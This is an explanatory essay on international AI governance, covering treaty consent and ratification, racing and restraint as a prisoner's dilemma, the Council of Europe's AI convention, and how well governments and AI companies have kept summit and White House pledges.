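# Why international agreements on AI are harder to reach and enforce than national policy, and what makes them bind

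## How rules bind companies and how they bind states

A government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by passing a law, which companies on its territory must obey even if they lobbied against it. Governments that want the same rule to apply in several countries have to negotiate a text, and each state takes on only the obligations it accepts, a principle international lawyers call state consent. There is no world legislature that can outvote a state that objects, and no world police force that can make it comply.

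Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no government has authority over states. States still cooperate a good deal. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) reviewed about fifteen years of theory on how they do so. Most of that theory uses simple game-theory models, which apply reasonably well to AI.

### Frontier AI and the countries that build it

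Most of the rules in dispute concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A developer trains such a model by running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power that training and running a model take, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Lawmakers like to use it as a measure because a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

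The United States and China dominate AI development. According to the research group Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models some months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that American companies mostly keep their models closed and rely on the most advanced chips, which US-led restrictions keep from China, while Chinese companies promote cheaper models that they publish openly. Other countries also have serious developers, such as France's Mistral AI, but an agreement that left out either the United States or China would miss a large share of the activity it concerns.

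Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on who measures it and how. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests to put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. Its overall abilities resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which put it about six months behind. On cyber skills, it matched an American model only four months older. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, however, it scored 42%,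 compared with 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Results from the autumn suggest a shorter lag. In October, Moonshot, another Chinese company, unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 index points. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026, and the lower end looks more likely than it did in the spring.

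That number measures the gap while both countries are developing AI as fast as they can. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of China's capability derives from the United States, through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. The gap could therefore shrink more slowly than today's figure suggests, so "six months" is the wrong estimate of how long the United States could pause before China caught up.

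### One rule by two routes

A modest rule might require anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set amount of compute to report the training run to the authorities. Whoever sets that threshold decides who must report. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, though it marks the second figure as speculative. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the model that made it famous. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4 and Grok 4 but not R1, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered only Grok 4.

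At the national level, a legislature passes a rule by majority vote, or a regulator issues it under powers the legislature has granted. AI companies can testify, lobby and sue, and this pressure often stalls or narrows bills. But the rule does not require the companies' agreement, and once it takes effect, it also binds those that opposed it. An agency then collects any reports the rule requires and can demand records from a company it suspects of a violation. If the company disputes a fine, a court decides, and if the court upholds the fine, the state can collect the money whether or not the company accepts the judgment.

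Diplomats drafting an international agreement have to settle what limits to set, what a report must contain and who can read it, and a state that dislikes the result can stay out. States then sign the final text. For most treaties, signing shows that a state intends to join but does not yet bind it to the terms, although it must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, which means formally declaring its consent, usually after approval at home. In the United States, that approval takes two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can keep the country out of a treaty that the president has signed.

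Even after some states ratify a treaty, it may not yet bind any of them. Treaties usually enter into force, or become legally binding on the states that have consented to them, only after a minimum number of states have ratified. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the general rules for making and ending treaties, needed 35 states to join. Its negotiators finished it in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. If AI keeps changing as fast as it has in the past few years, a treaty that took as long would govern an industry its drafters could not have foreseen.

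A treaty places duties on states, and a company that trains a large model is not a party to it. Each member state still has to make the reporting rule part of its own law before an agency can fine anyone, and in many countries that requires a new vote in the legislature. An international agreement therefore requires the same lawmaking as a national policy, but in every member state and after negotiation and ratification.

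### What holds a state to its word

The Vienna Convention's preamble notes that the principle of *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept", is universally recognised. Under the Convention's articles, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a parliament never passes the law needed to meet a treaty's reporting requirement, the state is still in breach.

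Lawyers call the Convention the "treaty on treaties". According to LegaCarta's database entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, it largely wrote down customary law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as binding. Customary rules can bind states that never signed or ratified a treaty, so consent is a looser requirement than it first appears. The United States, for example, signed the Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but treats much of it as law. No such custom exists for a specific new duty such as reporting training runs, so a state is bound only if it agrees.

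The duty to keep treaties is real law, and most governments take it seriously, but no agency enforces it. Suppose an American company trains a model above the reporting threshold and files nothing. The regulator finds out, fines it, and wins in court. Now suppose a state that has ratified the treaty lets one of its companies do the same. The International Court of Justice can hear the complaint only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those members include the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most for frontier AI, so each can block sanctions for its own violations.

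In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a stricter rule, a treaty among the NATO countries and China that would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that members would respond to a breach as they do under most treaties, with sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, and concludes that these measures would put little material pressure on great powers. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is valuable as long as a state expects to need partners, for example in trade. Finke doubts that a state with very advanced AI would need partners as much, so the risk to its reputation could deter it less even as it stood to gain more from cheating.

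### Racing, restraint and repetition

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the AI version, the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, such as keeping to an agreed limit on training. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first.

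| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 for doing the same and 5 for racing, because racing puts it ahead. If China races, the United States gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same reasoning holds for China. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. A promise made beforehand doesn't change this, because each country would still do better by breaking it.

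If the two players were American companies instead of states, a regulator could change the payoffs in the table. A fine of 3 points for racing would cut the payoff for racing from 5 to 2 if the rival holds back, and from 1 to −2 if the rival also races. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4 points to have the same effect. No regulator is in place to fine states, so any penalty has to come from the other state.

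The threat of punishment can come from the other player if the two meet again. In Fearon's example, each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because it knew that if it shot one down, it would lose its own. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Whether such a threat works depends on the shadow of the future, which is how much weight a state gives to expected later dealings when it decides what to do now. If that weight is *d*, a point in the next round is worth *d* points now. Suppose that each side responds to any cheating by racing in every later round.

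A state that keeps the deal gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). A state that keeps the deal therefore gets at least as much as one that cheats when *d* is ½ or more. At *d* = 0.9, keeping the deal yields 30 and cheating yields 14. At *d* = 0.4, the totals are 5 and about 5.7, so the deal collapses. Tit-for-tat needs a *d* of at least ⅔ because it is more forgiving, which a patient cheat could exploit by racing every other round.

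The sums also assume that each side can see what the other did, and that the game has no known last round. If both players knew which round was the last, each would race in it, having no later punishment to fear. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. This second assumption may not hold for AI, because some of the people in charge seem to believe that a last round is coming. ABC News reported that both countries were seeking a decisive advantage, and that President Trump had repeatedly declared that the nation leading on AI "wins". A leader who takes that literally gives little weight to later rounds, however long the two countries go on dealing with each other.

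AI may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is dangerous to the racer, because a hurried developer may lose control of what it builds, the 5 in the table could become a 2. Each side then does best by matching the other, whether the other races or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which the players mainly need assurance that the other side will hold back too. The only difference between the two tables is how bad winning the race is assumed to be. Fearon complains that most of the work in this kind of analysis goes into arguing about what the players' preferences are, with little help from the theory. The debate over AI supports his point. American technology leaders say that averting the worst outcomes depends on some cooperation with China, while Trump warns that regulation would give China the lead.

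Some international problems are coordination games, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does and so has no temptation to cheat. Fearon cites the political scientist Arthur Stein, whose examples were product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic. A country that broadcasts on the wrong frequency mostly spoils its own signal. Much technical work on AI looks similar. If several governments want reports on training runs, a common format lets a company fill in one form for all of them, and a government that invents its own format mainly makes trouble for itself. Honest reporting is different, because a state may gain by hiding a large run from its rivals. So a treaty on training runs would contain a coordination game over the form and quite possibly a prisoner's dilemma over whether companies and governments fill it in honestly.

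Fearon thinks that sorting problems into one game or the other misdescribes what negotiators face. Every side would nearly always prefer any of several deals to no deal, but the sides rank those deals differently, so they have to bargain over which one to adopt before anybody can enforce it. Even a form can favour the country whose companies already use it. With the reporting rule, the sides would probably argue first over the threshold, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered xAI's Grok 4 and one of 10²⁴ would have covered DeepSeek's R1 as well.

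## What it means for an agreement to be binding

A treaty can bind a state legally or practically. It binds legally when the state has a duty under international law and other states can hold it responsible for a breach. It binds practically when the state does something it would not otherwise have done. Either can occur without the other, though people often take a legal duty as a sign that a treaty changes what the state does.

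The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water put the same legal duty on every state that joined. More than a hundred did, but most had no nuclear weapons to test, so the treaty bound them legally without changing what they did.

The definition of AI shows the opposite case. In November 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, revised its definition of an "AI system". The definition is part of a recommendation that no government is legally required to follow. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Union (EU) nevertheless used the OECD's definition as the basis for the one in the AI Act, its general law on AI. The drafters of a European treaty on AI did the same. The EU would have needed some definition anyway, but the OECD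 text influenced which one it chose.

### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason. Effect is the change in behaviour that the agreement causes. Depth is how far the agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it.

Suppose a treaty caps the compute a developer may use in one training run. Without the treaty, one country's largest run next year would use 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The table gives four invented outcomes for that country, in units of 10²⁶ operations.

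| Cap in the treaty | Largest run without the treaty | Largest run with the treaty | Compliance | Depth | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | No | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the country complies fully and the treaty has no effect. In the third row, the country breaks the treaty, but the treaty still shrinks its largest run by a third. A high rate of compliance is therefore little evidence of whether a treaty works, because the negotiators may have asked only for what everyone was already doing.

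Compliance is also much easier to measure than effect. An inspector can in principle compare the actual run with the cap, but nobody can observe the run that would have happened without the treaty. If the country's developers stopped at 1 because a shipment of chips arrived late, observers would wrongly credit the treaty.

Depth depends on the state and on the date. A cap of 1 would restrict this country considerably but would have no effect on one whose largest run would use 0.04, roughly what DeepSeek used for R1. A cap that has no effect today may also become restrictive later. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply that the compute in leading training runs grew about 25-fold in two years. If the largest run this country wanted to do grew that fast, it would soon reach 75, and the cap of 5 in the first row would become a severe limit.

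### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal force also comes in degrees, which *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a commitment puts a state under a legal duty. Precision is how exactly the rules define what the state must do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Negotiators can raise or lower each of these independently.

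A national law that caps emissions of a pollutant would usually score high on all three. International agreements vary much more, as these ratings by Abbott and colleagues show.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
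| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

When an obligation is legal, a state harmed by a breach can make a legal claim and demand reparation, use any dispute procedure that both sides have accepted, or take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing a trade concession. The accused government has to defend itself by reference to the treaty's text and exceptions, and can't just reply that its interests have changed. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this makes much difference to behaviour, but they thought governments would hardly word their agreements so carefully if they believed it made none.

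Careful wording can also leave states with very little obligation. The International Monetary Fund's rules require members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Precise wording matters more in a treaty than in a national law. A legislature can pass a rule as vague as "take due care" because courts will work out what it means. Few treaties have a court to do this, so each state interprets a vague rule for itself, probably in its own favour.

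When an agreement has a court, more precise rules can reduce the authority delegated to it. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States wanted exact definitions of every crime so that the judges would have less to decide. The article *The Concept of International Delegation* concludes more generally that precision raises the level of legalization but may lower the level of delegation, so adding up the three scores can mislead.

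None of the three measures depth, or how strict the rules are. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left both strictness and compliance out of their definition so that researchers could use it to study whether legal form improves compliance. In an example they borrow, drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 is precise but doesn't change how fast they drive, while a vague sign reading "drive slowly" makes them slow to 40 if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed.

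### Why governments choose hard or soft law

Hard law imposes precise legal duties and gives a third party authority to apply them. Soft law usually means declarations, principles and pledges that states endorse without any legal obligation. Political scientists also call a legally binding treaty soft if it is vague or if no third party has authority over it. Abbott and colleagues don't think harder law is always better. They cite two of their own group, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that softer arrangements may suit states with diverse interests better and that governments usually choose vague wording deliberately.

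The main attraction of hard law is credibility. A state that breaks a treaty risks its reputation for keeping treaties in general, so other states have more reason to believe a treaty than a communiqué. A court can also settle questions the negotiators did not foresee. These advantages are largest where each side is tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma over racing to build more capable AI. They are small in coordination problems, such as choosing a common reporting format, where a published standard is probably enough.

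However, hard law takes longer to negotiate, because officials and legislators examine a text more closely if they will have to live with it. A government also gives up some control, particularly if a foreign court or inspectorate gains authority over a sensitive matter such as security. Hard law is also risky when nobody knows how its subject will develop. Suppose a treaty sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and developers then learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute. The treaty would miss the models its members meant to cover until they agreed on a new threshold.

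Governments can deal with that uncertainty in several ways. They can write an exact rule without legal force and see how it works. They can take on a legal duty but describe it loosely, or describe it exactly and make it easy to withdraw from. Loose wording also lets governments that disagree sign the same text, each reading it in its own way. This makes an agreement easier to reach but leaves the disagreement to be settled later.

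### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate the treaty, but China did not.

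Most duties in the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius are worded so that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures towards some end, such as protecting privacy, preventing discrimination, making someone accountable for harm or helping people to identify AI-generated content. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain, and enough information to contest the decision. Governments must also have a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and it should require testing before first use "where appropriate".

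Some duties are weaker still. Parties must only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They must also assess whether certain uses need a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

The word "maintain" allows a state to meet its obligations with laws it already has. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty confirms this, and adds that even guidance without legal force can count as a measure. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and did not intend to create new ones. The report is good evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

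A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must address the risks, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". These measures may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. Norway chose to apply the obligations in full, while Ukraine chose other measures.

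The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted a binding treaty to cover private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an article from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reports that the Assembly called on member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors. The Assembly also wanted to limit the exception for national security.

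That exception is broad. A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, so it can also exempt a company working for an intelligence agency. Other international law, including human rights law, still applies to these activities. The treaty does cover ordinary police work that doesn't involve national security, and civilian uses of systems that also have security purposes. It does not cover national defence at all.

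Of the treaty's exclusions, the one for research and development may matter most for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large model for internal research without the treaty applying. Once the company releases the model, its design and development should in principle comply as well. But the treaty contains no compute threshold and no duty to report a training run.

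The treaty's follow-up body is the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the member states meet. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend an interpretation of the treaty, which states should consider in good faith but have no legal duty to accept. States that disagree about what the treaty requires must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No international inspector checks the reports, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes. Each state appoints its own body to oversee compliance. This body must be independent and impartial but may sit inside a government department.

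On the three measures, the treaty scores high for obligation and low for precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues gave the same rating to an earlier Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities. The AI treaty delegates little itself, but the Council's member states already answer to the European Court of Human Rights under an older and much harder treaty. Someone in Norway whose rights an AI system violated might be able to take the case there. The United States, Japan and Canada are outside that court's jurisdiction, so for them the AI treaty would come with no comparable court.

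### Still waiting to enter into force

As of December 2026, the treaty is not yet in force, so the obligation does not yet bind anyone. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026, the entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. No later ratification is known, and even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

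The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. All 27 EU countries are Council members, but the European Commission proposed that the EU join the treaty alone, without its member countries becoming parties. It would reconsider if the EU failed to get 27 votes in the Conference. Under that plan, the three ratifications have to come from the Council's 19 other members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so the target is well within reach. None of them had ratified by late October, more than two years after the treaty opened for signature.

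### How much the treaty asks of the EU

The EU took twenty months from signature to join the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member governments gave their approval in April through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

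The treaty would have made no noticeable difference to companies in Europe. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before anyone had signed the treaty. The Commission had proposed to implement the treaty only through that Act and other EU law, and its list of duties already covered by the Act included most of the treaty's main principles. The EU will have to report to the Conference and share information with other parties. Otherwise, the treaty's depth for the EU is currently close to zero, and once the treaty is in force the EU can comply almost perfectly by doing what it already does.

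The Commission had a reason to stress the overlap between the treaty and the AI Act. The EU may conclude a treaty without its member countries if the treaty could affect common EU rules, so the more the treaty resembled the Act, the stronger the case for joining alone. The Commission said the Act covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent", which leaves room for some gaps, but the proposal included no new legislation to fill them.

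The treaty could come to constrain the EU more without any change to its text. If a future EU majority wanted to repeal much of the AI Act, the duty to "maintain" measures might make that harder, just as a generous compute cap becomes a real limit as training runs grow. I don't expect this to protect the Act much, because the duties are general enough that a much weaker law could satisfy them, and a party can leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

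Depth for the other signatories depends partly on whether they are seeking to join the EU. Seven of them, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for membership and would have to adopt EU law, including its rules on AI, to join. The United States has signed but not ratified. If it declared that it would use voluntary measures for private companies, ratification might require very little of frontier developers.

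### Whether a shallow treaty can become deeper

The best defence of a binding treaty with vague terms is that it can be a first step, and the usual precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 created legal duties but stated most of them in general terms. In 1987, governments added precise, detailed rules in the Montreal Protocol. They later set up a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply, which Abbott and colleagues thought had some effect on behaviour. On this view, a framework treaty gets governments to meet regularly and agree on vocabulary, and makes the next agreement easier to negotiate. A stricter first text might have kept some governments away.

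The AI treaty leaves room for the same development. Its preamble provides for further agreements on specific issues, and the explanatory report suggests using protocols, which are additional treaties attached to the first, for major changes. States can choose not to apply the full obligations to private companies, but the drafters expected these states' approaches to develop as they regulate the private sector. A state could then amend the declaration of its approach without renegotiating the treaty.

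Ozone is a favourable example, though. Abbott and colleagues also mention the whaling agreements, whose level of legalization stayed about the same even as their content changed, and the international rules on exchange rates, which became weaker when governments gave up fixed rates. The Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in 1981 and adopted a protocol to modernise it in 2018. If an AI treaty took that long to update, the systems its original rules covered would have been out of use for decades.

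An amendment to deepen the AI treaty's obligations would take effect only if every party accepted it, so a single government could block it. A protocol could avoid that veto by binding only the states that ratify it, but the states that would have to change the most could then stay out. The Conference that would discuss either option cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

Even a successful protocol would have limits. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, so governments would need to negotiate rules on military AI elsewhere. Because China did not help to draft the treaty, it could join only once the treaty is in force and every existing party consents to inviting it.

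## What non-binding declarations achieve

While the Council of Europe's treaty awaits ratifications, most of what governments have promised each other about AI is in declarations without legal force. Critics argue that these declarations have little influence because the wording is too vague to show when a state has broken its promise, nobody is responsible for checking, states lose very little by ignoring their promises, and governments mainly endorse what they already intended to do.

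There is now some evidence on all four claims. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and researchers have scored how well states and companies kept some of their other promises on AI.

### The four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed its main text | Who held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
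| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power |

Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the risks of frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the United States, China and the other countries attending agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to address them, while recognising that their approaches might differ. The declaration sets no limits on models and no deadlines for policies. The easiest item to check was a plan to meet again in 2024, and the governments did meet that year.

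In Seoul, leaders signed a short declaration, and ministers signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian government published both as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

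The Paris statement, nine months later, set no such thresholds. The ministers' promise had a date, so outsiders could check it, but they could hardly call it broken, because the ministers had promised only a plan and an ambition, and officials may have drafted proposals anyway.

By then the subject had changed, and the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI dealt more with access to the technology than with catastrophic risk. Leicht explains in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that as more governments began to care about AI, fewer went along with Britain's focus on safety. One of the few concrete items in Paris was an observatory of AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency opened that April.

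The United States and the United Kingdom rejected the Paris statement, according to Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. China signed it, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

India's summit drew the most supporters. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 88 signatories, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports more than ninety. The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, trusted systems and economic growth. It contains no concrete commitments, but it highlights several voluntary projects, such as one to pool research capacity. Observers can check little beyond whether those projects exist.

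The refusals suggest that signing even a non-binding declaration has consequences. If it had none, the United States and Britain could have endorsed the Paris statement to please their hosts. They probably expected others to cite the statement against them later, though they may also have refused in order to send a message to voters and companies at home. Either reason would make a government reluctant to sign, but one that has already signed may still face few consequences for ignoring the statement.

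### Vague words and nobody to check them

In the Bletchley declaration's main passage on frontier AI, governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times, and each government decides for itself what they mean. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that a government had done nothing it could call cooperation.

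Violations of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer are much easier to identify. Each party "shall ensure" that its yearly consumption of certain chemicals "does not exceed" its 1986 level, starting in the seventh month after the treaty enters into force. Developing countries had ten more years. Parties report their figures to a secretariat every year, and anyone with the figures for 1986 and the year in question can tell whether a country has complied.

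A promise can be fairly precise without legal force. In Seoul, AI companies each promised to publish a specific document by a set deadline. Vague wording is a fair complaint about the governments' summit texts, but not about all soft law.

The complaint about checking is also justified. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the series still relied on informal rules, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. A new host has little reason to spend its own summit auditing the promises made at the last one. Before the Paris summit, the research organisation GovAI had advised the hosts to do so in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, which warned that the credibility of the series depended on governments and companies keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

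A year later, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the New Delhi summit had created no means of enforcement either, and looked to the United Nations' talks in Geneva to supply some. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, undertook in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track the summit promises itself. As a volunteer, it has no right to see anything governments don't publish.

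### How governments score on their AI pledges

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has been checking other summit promises for decades. It picks some pledges from each Group of Seven (G7) summit and searches public sources for what each member did about them. A member gets 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance, and 0% for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. A sister group does the same for the G20, a larger group of major economies.

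Kirton, a member of the G7 group, reports that compliance with AI pledges has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for pledges on all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. However, the 92% average covers only four of the 32 AI pledges that leaders made at the four summits concerned.

Compliance also varies with what the leaders pledged. The table gives results from three of the Toronto reports: Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*; Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*; and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. The last row is a pledge on another subject, for comparison.

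| Summit | Pledge | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7, Biarritz, 2019 | "Continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI and share research | 100% |
| G20, New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and "further discussions" on governing AI | 100% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure energy systems and supply chains | 88% |
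| G7, Kananaskis, 2025 | Develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals, with minimum criteria | 31% |

All twenty G20 members got full marks in 2023, including the United States, China and Russia. Raina and Batra accepted old initiatives as well as new ones, and even a verbal affirmation could count towards a member's score. The first evidence they cite for Argentina is a seminar on AI and web accessibility, held ten days after the summit. It was the third in its series, so the organisers had presumably planned it before the leaders made their commitments. Argentina also got credit for a United Nations resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, so every UN member state could have claimed the same credit.

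The minerals pledge was harder because it required a new document with particular contents. No G7 member earned a full score for it, and three got zero. One pledge about minerals can't prove much about AI, and loose wording doesn't guarantee a high score, since the same leaders' promise to "support countries facing debt challenges" scored 56%. Governments seem to do best when they promise to keep doing what they already want to do. Most G7 governments were keen for their small firms to adopt AI, so promising to "sustain" their spending on it was easy.

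The Toronto scores measure only compliance. To estimate the effect of a pledge, the researchers would have to compare what members did with what similar countries did without a pledge, or with what the members had planned before the summit. Judging by the seminar, the pledge probably had no effect in Argentina.

### What companies promised and what they did

Governments asked companies for many of their pledges and announced them at summits, although company pledges are not agreements between states. These pledges tend to be more specific than the governments' own promises, and researchers have checked them more closely.

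In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

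The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only that July, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures.

Some high scores are no more reliable. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images scored 92%, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and could pass without doing anything. The eight that did averaged 84%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a US agency access to their models.

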